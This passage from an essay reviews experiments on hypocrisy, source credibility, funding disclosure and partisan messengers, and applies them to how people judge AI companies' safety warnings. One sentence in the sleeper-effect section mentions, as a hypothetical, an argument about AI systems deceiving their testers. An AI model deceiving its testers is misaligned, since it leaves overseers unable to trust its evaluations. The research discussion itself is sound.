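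A rival theory holds that people object to any moral reward a hypocrite has not earned, whether or not the hypocrite has deceived anyone. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) tested it in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, which reports seven experiments with 3,468 people of 64 nationalities. Participants judged a man who worked in a disreputable business, such as selling tobacco, and gave to charity. They found him more hypocritical, and his gifts less praiseworthy, when he gave to an anti-smoking cause than when he gave to an anti-obesity one. He gave anonymously, so his gifts couldn't have sent a false signal to anyone. Participants inferred that he was trying to ease his conscience. According to the British Psychological Society, he seemed less hypocritical when the good deed brought him no relief than when it cleared his conscience completely.

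An AI company that pays for safety research resembles the tobacco seller, because it spends money on preventing a harm that its own business may cause. If people reacted similarly, they would give the company less credit for spending a million dollars on AI safety than for spending a million on malaria nets. That would be a perverse reason to prefer the nets. People might recognise that the company's research may make its models safer, whereas the tobacco seller's gift does nothing to make his cigarettes safer. But they might also be harder on the company because it can advertise its good deeds.

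### The advocate and the advice

For AI safety, whether people reject the speaker's recommendations matters more than whether they dislike the speaker. Climate change offers the closest parallel, because critics have long attacked scientists and campaigners over their flights and houses. Scientists don't seem to lose credibility just by taking sides. *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (Strelich, 2016) describes an experiment on reactions to a fictional scientist who engaged in various kinds of advocacy. Private conduct that contradicts the advocacy is much more damaging.

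Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, recruited 3,646 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications. He advises his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. He also recommends one of six policies: regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, taxing emissions, building nuclear plants, stabilising the population, investing in renewable energy or expanding public transport. An audience member then asks how much energy he uses at home. In half the versions, he has a modest house, a low energy bill, green electricity and efficient appliances. In the other half, he has a large house and a high bill, and has not yet switched to green electricity or efficient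 appliances. The six policies and two houses made twelve vignettes, and each participant read one.

The team measured credibility by agreement with six statements, with the total scored from -1 to +1. The frugal researcher averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. The team's 2016 study used the same audience question but included only advice on personal behaviour, and the averages were +0.55 and 0.00. The effect of the researcher's house therefore held up in the later study, which had a sample about six times as large.

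The researcher's wasteful conduct reduced his credibility much more than it reduced support for the policy he proposed. On a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, participants who had read about the wasteful researcher typically rated his policy about 0.2 points lower. That is 5 per cent of the scale, compared with 22 per cent for the difference in credibility. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the gap was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

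Some of this contrast comes from the way the team defined credibility. One of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and another was that he has good reasons for his behaviour. A participant who trusted his science completely would still have had to rate him lower on the first. The other four statements, about his sincerity, his authority on climate science, his credibility and the quality of his advice, are closer to what a listener needs to know before believing a warning. A combined score can't show how far the rating for each statement fell.

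Attari and colleagues also report much larger differences, which readers could easily mistake for effects of hypocrisy. In their statistical model, the share of people who intend to save energy at home rises from 32 per cent among those who give the researcher the lowest possible credibility rating to 92 per cent among those who give him the highest. Among participants who read about a carbon tax, 26 of the 34 who rated him below -0.5 opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who rated him above +0.75 supported it. The experimenters randomly assigned the researcher's house, but participants decided for themselves how far to trust him. People who already favour a carbon tax will probably think well of a man who recommends one, so part of the correlation may come from their opinions affecting their trust.

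A wasteful house lowered the researcher's average credibility to about zero, well above the bottom of the scale. Even if the whole correlation between credibility and intention is causal, a rough calculation from the fitted curve suggests that this drop would lower intention only from about 84 to 72 per cent. For the policies, the expected gap in support is the difference in credibility multiplied by the model's estimate of how strongly credibility goes with support. This gives 0.26 points for the carbon tax, close to the gap in the experiment, and 0.41 points for nuclear power, about twice the gap in the experiment.

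A British experiment added a comparison group that read about no advocate. Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024), in *Leading by example from high-status individuals*, surveyed 1,267 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some read an interview in which a politician or celebrity called for new technology, international agreements and lifestyle changes such as flying less and eating less meat. The interviewer asked whether the leader had made these lifestyle changes. In one version the leader had made them two years earlier, and in the other the leader had not made them yet. The comparison group read a report with much the same content but no leader.

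Participants who read about the leader who acted were slightly more willing to change their own lives than those who read about the leader who didn't, averaging 1.35 and 1.14 respectively on a scale where zero is neutral (*d* = 0.19). The report without a leader worked about as well as the one about the leader who acted, and better than the one about the leader who didn't. This suggests that an inconsistent advocate makes advice less persuasive, while a consistent one adds little. The effects were almost the same for politicians and celebrities.

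The leaders' reputations depended much more on their conduct, and those who followed their own advice seemed far more credible, trustworthy and competent. Yet Westlake and colleagues found that the leaders' conduct had no significant effect on people's wider views of climate change, including how worried they were and how serious they thought the threat was. This may be the most relevant result for AI companies, because it suggests that a hypocrite can lose followers without making people think the danger is smaller.

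The result may not carry over to AI, however. The British adults surveyed in 2021 had been hearing about climate change from many sources for decades, so a fictional celebrity was unlikely to change their minds in either direction. Somebody who has heard about AI risk mainly from AI executives has fewer other sources to rely on when the executives lose credibility. People can also weigh a carbon tax for themselves, but they depend much more on the company's word when judging a warning about an unreleased model. Hypocrisy could therefore do more damage to a company's warning than to the researcher's policies.

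*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) tested whether politicians' hypocrisy affects donations to the climate cause. In the study, 706 Americans saw social media posts about politicians who had done something bad for the climate, involving private jets, the fossil fuel industry or the meat industry. Participants whose posts also showed the politicians preaching green principles found the conduct less acceptable, rating it 2.83 on average against 3.49, and reported more anger, frustration and worry. Everyone then divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would make a donation based on one randomly chosen person's answer. Reading about hypocrisy made no difference to how people divided the money. The incentive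 was weak, since any one participant's choice was unlikely to count, but people who supported climate policies gave noticeably more to the environmental charity, so the task reflected people's views on climate.

The penalty for hypocrisy also varied. It was smaller among participants who supported climate policies and among those on the same political side as the hypocrite. *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (London Business School, 2024) similarly reports that people tend to accuse enemies and defend allies. If the same is true of AI, accusations of hypocrisy will mostly persuade people who already doubted the warnings. In the 2016 climate study, however, a large carbon footprint reduced the researcher's credibility both among people who cared about climate change and among those who didn't. Supporters of a cause may excuse an ally's hypocrisy and still trust the ally a little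 less.

### When the advocate changes

Lost credibility can return quickly. In a second study, Attari and colleagues told 1,772 people about a researcher who had once flown all over the world to give talks or used far more energy at home than the average person. He had since changed nothing, changed somewhat or changed completely. The partly reformed flyer still took two trips a year and gave his other talks by video. The partly reformed householder had put in efficient light bulbs and improved his thermostat settings. The completely reformed householder had moved to a smaller house, insulated it and installed solar panels.

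The researcher who changed nothing had about the same credibility as the wasteful researcher in the 2016 study. Both partial and complete reform raised his credibility to roughly that of the frugal researcher, and participants' intentions to save energy recovered as well. People judged him on his current behaviour. The light bulbs seem a minor change, but they did alter the conduct that had damaged his credibility.

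Earlier experiments that O'Connor and colleagues review support the same conclusion. The same inconsistency seems less hypocritical when the bad behaviour comes before the good advice, because people assume that the speaker has changed for the better. Advice to "do as I say, not as I've done" also seems more sincere from someone who has suffered for what they did. Both effects help a former smoker with damaged lungs, but not an AI company that warns about AI while building it, because the company keeps building after its warnings and has prospered.

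In the reform study, the story told participants that the researcher had changed, so they had no reason to doubt it, whereas the public usually learns of a company's reforms from the company. Outsiders can also see a researcher's solar panels more easily than a company's new rule about when to stop training a model. Conduct that people can observe may be especially persuasive. Westlake and colleagues cite a study by Kraft-Todd and others of solar power campaigns, in which people were more likely to buy panels from ambassadors who had paid to put them on their own homes. That study is useful because it recorded purchases, whereas most of the climate experiments recorded intentions.

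A government can also remove the inconsistency by law. In *More than Symbols*, Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,010 people in France about two burdensome climate measures: a lower motorway speed limit and a ban on domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under five hours. Some participants read only about the burdensome measure. For others, the announcement also required government officials to take trains instead of planes within France, or restricted the use of private jets by the richest citizens. Support for the measures rose significantly when they came with one of these rules, although the rules would hardly reduce emissions and did nothing to ease the burden on ordinary drivers and travellers.

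The researchers then interviewed 63 people, who talked about fairness, resentment of elites and doubts that the government was serious. Further experiments reproduced the effect, one of them with more than 2,600 respondents according to the Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action*. In these experiments, support for the costly measures fell when the announcement explicitly ruled out the measures aimed at elites. People seem to object to leaders exempting themselves, and a rule against this can reassure them even if they think no better of any individual minister.

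Voluntary action by companies may work differently. Tallent and colleagues contrast their result with research by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, who found that modest voluntary commitments by firms can weaken public support for regulating them. In AI, the equivalent of the train rule would be a law that visibly restrained the companies calling for restraint. A company's own pledge might also reassure people, but if it led them to think no law was needed, it would undermine the call for regulation it was meant to make credible.

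### Can a company be an honest hypocrite?

Amodei's admission that leading companies speed up the field resembles the confession in the honest hypocrite experiment, since he is admitting to the same conduct he warns about. If the comparison holds, people may call him a hypocrite without doing him much harm. Jordan and her colleagues' participants still saw honest hypocrites as more hypocritical than people who made no moral claims, but didn't think they were trying to claim credit they hadn't earned.

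An honest hypocrite calls her own conduct wrong, but Amodei defends his company's conduct as right as long as rivals keep building, so the comparison is weaker on this point. People may judge his defence more harshly than a plain confession.

Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, examined nuanced stances on honesty in six studies with 3,545 people. In the first, 1,021 participants read a television interview with an invented candidate for local office, Matthew Johnson, who belonged to their own party. When the reporter asked about honesty in politics, he answered either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it sometimes is. Participants then learned that he had lied about the source of his campaign money. He seemed less hypocritical when he had said lying was sometimes okay, but he also seemed less moral (*d* = 0.49), and participants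 were less willing to vote for him.

The reason was that people expected a candidate who had called lying acceptable to lie more often in future, and this lowered their opinion of his morals over four times as much as his consistency raised it. The penalty for nuance appeared in all five experiments, with *d* ranging from 0.34 to 0.71. It appeared even among participants who thought that lying is sometimes okay. Only 8 per cent of the people whom the researchers questioned in Chicago parks said that lying is never okay. The penalty was smaller for speakers who called lying "rarely" acceptable than for those who said "sometimes". In the final study, American government officials correctly expected that admitting to flexibility would be judged more harshly than hypocrisy.

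This gives AI companies a bad incentive. Suppose one company promises never to release a model it considers dangerous, and another says it might have to accept some danger to keep up with its rivals. The second describes the situation more accurately. But if the public reacts as it did to Johnson, the first will be more trusted, perhaps even after it breaks its promise. Companies that have loosened their safety pledges would then be better off than if they had made vaguer ones from the start. However, Huppert and colleagues studied only statements about honesty, and Johnson told one selfish lie. People may find competitive pressure a better excuse than a wish to hide campaign donors, and a company that repeatedly breaks promises may lose the trust its first promise earned.

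A company also gains more from its conduct than the honest hypocrites in the experiments do. Becky gets some free music, while a company that builds what it fears gets revenue, investment and some of the best engineers in the world, and keeps all of these after it confesses. If people dislike hypocrites only for misleading them, a full confession should remove the objection. It may not if they dislike unearned moral rewards, because the company can keep its reputation for conscience while making money from building what it fears.

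People may also judge OpenAI and Anthropic more harshly for hypocrisy because their leaders seem competent. Dong (2021) found that how competent people seem helps determine when their hypocrisy provokes outrage, even if their competence is unrelated to the hypocritical act. The study calls this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect". An expert who contradicts his own advice presumably looks less like someone who slipped and more like someone who worked out that he could get away with it.

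It is unclear how far these reactions extend from individuals to companies. The climate researcher can turn down his heating on his own, but a chief executive who wants to slow down has to deal with directors, investors, staff and customers. Listeners might treat those constraints as an excuse, or as proof that the warning was never going to matter. O'Connor and colleagues cite studies in which firms that seemed hypocritical suffered in reputation and share price. But the honest hypocrites in the experiments confessed on their own behalf, and a firm's confession might look like public relations.

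The samples and the timing add further doubt. Attari and colleagues' participants were well educated and leaned left, with about 40 per cent calling themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 14 per cent conservative or extremely conservative. The British and French studies used broader samples and still found that leaders' conduct matters. But all three countries are wealthy democracies, and psychologists have suggested that people in some cultures judge a gap between words and deeds less severely. Nearly all the participants reacted within minutes of reading about a stranger, and Attari and colleagues did not test how long the loss of credibility lasts. A real executive's audience has years of other news about the company to draw on, which could weaken the effect of one inconsistency or make it seem part of a pattern.

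An experiment could settle some of this by giving people the same AI warning from companies that differ only in whether they admit to speeding up the race and how much they earn from doing so. If admitting it restored trust in companies that earned little but not in those that earned a lot, that would show that people held the gains against the company. The experiment would also need to ask participants afterwards how dangerous they think AI is, since a company could regain their trust without changing their view of the danger.

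## Experiments on funding, bias and disclosed conflicts of interest

An AI company could follow its own advice fully and still have a financial interest in what it says. To study how audiences treat a speaker they have reason to doubt, researchers usually keep a message the same and change its named source or funder. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did this with students in a Yale history course. The students read four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine, and each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class considered trustworthy, while others saw it attributed to the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 per cent considered trustworthy.

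The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again straight after reading and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended every session, giving 244 readings, half of them attributed to a trusted source. Hovland and Weiss measured persuasion as the percentage of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the percentage after which a student had moved away. Straight after reading, the result was 23.0 percentage points for trusted sources and 6.6 for distrusted ones.

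The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 81.5 per cent and 84 per cent of the factual questions correctly. But in 14 of 16 comparisons, they considered an article less fair, or its conclusion less justified by its facts, when it carried a distrusted name. The articles were otherwise identical, so distrust of the source also lowered the students' opinion of its arguments.

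The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer's score was 36 per cent and *Pravda*'s was zero, while on cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Oppenheimer was a nuclear physicist and *Pravda* was a Soviet newspaper, so they differed in more than honesty. *When Do Sources Persuade* describes a cleaner design, in which researchers invented a news outlet and made it look more credible to some people than to others. The extra credibility made the outlet's opinion pieces more persuasive on the more partisan topics but not on a less political one.

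### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later the trusted sources' score had fallen to about 12 per cent and the distrusted sources' score had risen to about 14, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Among students who had not already shared a distrusted source's view, 93 per cent could name the source straight after reading, but only 55 per cent could a month later. The sample was too small to show whether the students who forgot the source were the ones who changed their minds.

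Later research found the effect only under certain conditions. According to Albarracín (2017), the message must be strong, and the reason for doubting it must fade from memory. Social Action Lab, Albarracín's research group, adds that the effect is stronger among people who are able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learn that the source is unreliable only after hearing it.

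Someone who reads a careful argument about AI systems deceiving their testers, and later learns that the company behind it is about to sell shares, might therefore dismiss it at first and partly believe it a month later. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people always think of a speaker and a position together. Many people hear warnings about AI as news about Amodei or Altman, so they may never forget who gave the warning. Social Action Lab describes a reverse pattern in politics, where audiences mainly want to form an impression of the speaker and so remember the speaker but forget the arguments. If people listen to AI executives as they listen to politicians, they could remember their opinion of the executive longer than anything they learned about the danger.

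### Biased or dishonest

Hovland and Weiss asked students only whether a source was trustworthy. *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) distinguishes untrustworthy sources, who are dishonest, from biased ones, who have a skewed view but may report it sincerely. A father who says that his daughter is the best violinist in her school may believe it, but other parents won't rely on his opinion. A second article by the same psychologists, *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020), treats perceived bias as affecting credibility and persuasion independently of perceived dishonesty.

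Seeming biased and seeming dishonest both make a speaker less persuasive, but they have different effects when the speaker changes sides. A biased speaker's change is surprising and therefore persuasive, like the hawkish adviser's recommendation against an attack. A dishonest speaker might say whatever is useful that day, so a change is less surprising and less informative. If the violinist's father says that another girl played better, the other parents will probably believe him. They would have less reason to believe a notorious flatterer, who might only be trying to please someone.

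Critics of AI companies often allege dishonesty when their evidence supports only bias. Calling a warning fear-based marketing implies that the company doesn't believe it. A different criticism is that people who join an AI laboratory already expect AI to transform the world, and that their colleagues, salaries and shares encourage them to keep expecting it. People in that position could be sincere and still warn far too often. In the earlier numerical example, the company that warned about 60 per cent of the safe technologies could have done so without lying.

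A personal sacrifice counters only the charge of dishonesty. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that Coxon had judged the danger correctly. Someone who suspects bias needs people with different leanings to review the same evidence.

### Funding labels on medical research

A 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested how people respond when they can see both a speaker's interest and the quality of the evidence. In it, 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of invented trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. The summary named the funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health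 (the US government's medical research agency), or named no funder. There were 27 versions in all (Darrow 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*). Each doctor read three, which together covered every level of rigour and every kind of funding.

The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, but they also found industry-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked down industry research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies". This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour.

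Other readers defended the doctors. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a summary doesn't reveal some faults. A company may withhold data, leave trials with unwelcome results unpublished or have a ghostwriter draft the article. If companies do these things more than other funders, doctors are right to place somewhat less trust in a company's trial, even one that looks excellent, though nobody knows how much less.

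That defence justifies discounting company-funded trials, but the discount should shrink as rigour rises. A large, blinded, randomised trial prevents some ways of biasing a result, such as choosing healthier patients for the new drug or judging their recovery generously. It doesn't prevent a company from leaving the trial unpublished if it fails, so some discount should remain. Doctors who applied much the same discount at every level of rigour seem to have reacted to the company's name without considering which kinds of bias were still possible.

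Doctors may not discount this much in ordinary reading. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the participants knew the trials were not real and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. Anyone who knows that will look at the funding line. Two European experiments hid their purpose, and in both the discount almost disappeared.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 summaries of real industry-funded trials, all of which favoured the new treatment. One version of each summary named no funder, another named the company, and a third also listed which authors worked for the company or had other ties to it. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. Their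 confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company than when it named no funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

But the researchers had planned the experiment to detect only a large effect. Their results are compatible with anything from a 1.3-point drop to a 0.4-point rise when doctors saw the full disclosure. French doctors may also have assumed that the unlabelled trials were company-funded, since so many drug trials are.

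Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of "vinquerine", a new drug for psychosis. Credibility averaged 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't. When asked afterwards about funding in general, the psychiatrists gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. They evidently knew about the problem but didn't take it into account when rating the trial.

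The psychiatrists rated the trial 0.81 points more credible when vinquerine worked no better than an existing drug and had important side effects than when it succeeded. A company that reports its own drug's failure is making a statement against its interest, and should get more credit for it than a neutral funder would. But the increase was the same whoever had paid for the trial, even though psychiatrists have good professional reason to be alert to drug companies' motives.

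Closer ties, such as employment, may provoke more doubt than a grant does. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an earlier experiment in which readers of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, received an article about shingles. They found it less valid and believable when its authors declared that they worked for a drug company, invented for the experiment, than when the authors declared no competing interests. Employees also write most AI companies' safety research.

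People without medical training also react to company involvement before there are any results to judge. Besley and colleagues (2017) asked people about proposed partnerships to study the health risks of food. Participants thought less of a partnership that included a large food company, even when it also included partners they trusted, such as a university. If people react the same way to AI safety research, a company that sponsors a university's work may reduce trust in that work instead of gaining trust for itself.

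### Advisers who disclose

A journal adds a funding disclosure after an article's results are fixed, but an adviser who must disclose a conflict of interest can still change the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how disclosure affects advice. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part in a task that involved estimating the value of six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Estimators saw the jars only from a distance and earned money for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers also earned money when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more the higher the estimator guessed, and the researchers told only some of these advisers' estimators about this incentive.

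Disclosure made the advisers' suggestions more biased, and the estimators did not discount them enough to make up for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden incentive suggests $20, and the estimator, who takes a little off any advice, guesses $19. When the incentive is disclosed, the adviser suggests $24. The estimator is now more sceptical and takes off $3, but her guess of $21 is $3 too high instead of $1.

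Advisers had two reasons to exaggerate. They expected estimators to discount the advice, so they raised their suggestions to compensate. They may also have felt that exaggeration was now fair, since the estimator "has been warned". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined these two mechanisms in further experiments, calling the first strategic exaggeration and the second moral licensing.

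The estimators' mistake is harder to explain, because they knew about the incentive and earned money for being right. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which includes the coin-jar study, suggests several causes. Much bias is unconscious, but people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they correct little for an adviser who seems honest. They also tend to exempt their own adviser. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies influence doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being influenced.

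People's estimates also tend to lean towards a number they have already considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then guessed the actual year, which was 451. Their guesses leaned towards the year they had made from their phone number, although they knew that it had nothing to do with Attila. A listener who hears an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, and who suspects that the researcher is biased, might likewise settle on 5 per cent without asking whether 10 was a sensible starting point. A company's figure for how rarely its model makes a dangerous mistake could also act as an anchor.

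As Decision Science News noted in *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, Cain and his colleagues did not claim that disclosure always backfires. Sunita Sah, a psychologist at Cornell University, later found that disclosure can make advice more or less biased, depending on what advisers think their role demands. Disclosure reminds them of the prevailing norm, so they become more careful where that norm is "clients first" and greedier where it is "self-interests first". The students with the coin jars had no professional code to be reminded of. AI companies have staff with both kinds of norm. A safety researcher and a salesperson may work on the same launch, and the effect of disclosure could depend on which of them writes the announcement.

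The effect of disclosure also depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In the first of three experiments by Sah and George Loewenstein, 97 pairs of people played an online game for gift cards (Medical Xpress, 2014). One person in each pair advised the other, who could see only a small part of a grid, on how many dots the whole grid contained. The adviser earned more if the other person guessed too high. In *Nothing to Declare*, their article on the experiments, Sah and Loewenstein conclude that disclosure generally does little about conflicts that advisers can't avoid. It can help when advisers can avoid them, because some then refuse the conflict so that they have nothing to disclose.

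An AI company can't avoid profiting from its models, but an outside evaluator who vouches for them can refuse shares in the company, and an academic who does so can refuse its consulting fees. Requiring evaluators to publish such ties might lead some to give them up, which would be better than disclosing them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice even as they trust it less, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in the six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Once an adviser has said "I get a bonus if you choose this", refusing can feel like taking the bonus away or accusing the adviser of greed. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Members of the public who read an AI company's statements at home feel little of this pressure, but an official who has to negotiate with the company's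 staff every month is more exposed to it.

Disclosure can also harm honest advisers. In most earlier experiments the conflicted adviser gave bad advice, so any loss of trust was deserved. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which the advice was good but the adviser still had to disclose a conflict. They describe a "disclosure penalty", in which a required disclosure damages the relationship more than the advice warrants. But when the advice goes against the disclosed interest, the disclosure can act as an "altruistic signal" and earn trust.

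Reputation also restrains advisers, though it may not combine well with disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar game in which advisers had a reputation to protect, and found that this curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure. Reputation can have this effect because clients eventually find out what the jar held. Customers likewise soon learn whether an AI model is as reliable as its maker said. But if a company predicts that AI might escape human control within a decade, nobody can check the prediction in time to punish the company for exaggerating.

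Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the more encouraging experiments generalize well to real professions. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most doctors with conflicts of interest are biased rather than dishonest, in the terms Wallace and colleagues use, and their patients have no obvious lie to correct for. The same is probably true of many people at AI companies.

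### Disclaimers on AI systems

AI products already come with a warning, usually a line saying that answers may be wrong. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice about finance, health and AI, with either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated their trust in the passages about AI at an average of 3.84 out of 5, a little below the 4.15 for health. In written comments, some said that the disclaimer made the AI seem honest, and one found its information more believable because it seemed to know its limits.

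The study is small and its main measure is weak. Todkar asked participants how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and those who had seen no disclaimer averaged 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the most influential format. The difference between formats was not statistically significant, and most participants had a master's degree. The comments show that some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but not how many do or whether they go on to rely on wrong answers.

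Still, the reaction is not unreasonable. Cain suggests that a doctor who volunteers that a drug's maker funds her research may seem more open, or more knowledgeable, and so gain her patient's trust. But an AI company puts the same disclaimer under every answer, right or wrong, so users can't learn from it which answers to check. A careless company can also add it as easily as a careful one. Users would have something to act on if the model expressed doubt only about its less reliable answers.

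### What disclosure can do for reassurances and for warnings

When a company says that its model is safe, everybody already knows it has an interest in saying so. Disclosing that it earns money from the model adds nothing, and may do harm if staff feel that, having warned customers, they can now oversell. Disclosure is more useful when it covers what outsiders don't know, such as who ran the safety tests, who paid them, what the company left out and whether the testers needed its permission to publish. These details help listeners tell a strong reassurance from a weak one, which the doctors in Kesselheim's study could not do from the word "industry".

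Kesselheim and his colleagues reached a similar view of their own field. They called financial disclosure important but also wanted companies to stop reporting results selectively, share their protocols and data, and let independent reviewers check the outcomes. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues more generally that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. When a reassurance comes with a disclosure, people may realize that they need better evidence, but they still have to get it from another source.

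Disclosure could be more useful for warnings, because listeners don't know whether a company gains or loses by issuing them. In the earlier numerical example, a listener who knew which was true would have treated the warning as either very weak or very strong evidence. An AI company could help listeners judge its warnings by publishing which laws it lobbies for, what they would cost it and its rivals, and whether its sales staff use the dangers as a selling point. Listeners would have to allow for the company's choice of what to publish, and the disclosures might show that it gains in some ways and loses in others.

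Even from a complete list of a company's conflicts of interest, a listener would learn only how far to rely on the company's word. If listeners react as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did, they will also discount a warning backed by data and code as much as one with no support. A company with a well-supported warning would do better to let outside scientists it does not pay repeat the experiment and publish the result, whatever they find.

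## Experiments on political messengers and counter-accusations

The Dutch psychiatrists did not find a drug company more credible for reporting that its own drug had failed, although the company had good reason to hide the result. Political audiences have often reacted more strongly to statements against the speaker's interest, perhaps because people know what positions to expect from Republicans and Democrats.

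The best-known early demonstration used a prosecutor and a criminal as speakers rather than politicians. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an interview about how strict the courts should be. Some students believed the speaker was a prosecutor, and others believed he was Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted criminal. Napolitano persuaded almost nobody when he called for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he called for stricter ones. The students had no reason to think him honest in either case, but a criminal gains nothing from longer sentences, so they couldn't attribute his call for stricter courts to self-interest.

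Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken set out this reasoning more fully in 1978. Their participants learned about a politician's background or audience, then read his speech taking the environmental side in a dispute over a company's pollution. If he was an environmentalist, or was talking to environmentalists, they could explain the speech without assuming the company had done much harm. If he was friendly to business and talking to business people, the most likely remaining explanation was that the evidence against the company was strong, and participants found him more persuasive. Such a speech removes the suspicion that the speaker's leanings have distorted what he knows, or that he is saying what his listeners want to hear despite knowing better. Wallace and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between bias and dishonesty.

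### Party messengers

Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling applied the idea to war in their 2009 article *Shot by the Messenger*, which combined an experiment with a national survey about Iraq. Praise from a president's allies and criticism from his opponents both serve the speaker's interests, so Baum and Groeling expected neither to change many minds. They expected criticism from his own party to hurt him most and praise from the other party to help him most. As they expected, rhetoric that hurt the speaker's own party moved opinion more than rhetoric that helped it. Journalists also prefer to report quarrels inside the governing party, so the messages that damage a president most get the most coverage. An AI executive who says the industry could end in disaster probably makes news for the same reason.

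In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested whether unlikely speakers could correct a false belief. In 2009 Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote that under President Obama's health care reform a "death panel" would decide who deserved treatment. The claim was false, but in a poll the following year a third of Americans believed it.

In May 2010 Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults. A control group read nothing, a second group read a news story that repeated the rumour, and a third read the rumour followed by a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. Two more groups read the corrected story with a quotation added at the end from a politician who had helped draft the provisions behind the rumour, either the Republican senator John Isakson or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer. One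 quotation called the rumour "nuts" and the other called it a "blatant lie", but a separate check with 1,354 people found them equally strong.

Participants then said whether they thought the reform required elderly patients to discuss options such as euthanasia with government officials. Berinsky focused on the 55 per cent who passed two attention checks, and questioned 699 of them again about a week later.

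| What participants read | Rejected the rumour: everyone | Rejected it: careful readers | Rejected it: careful readers a week later | Supported the reform: careful readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% | 37% |

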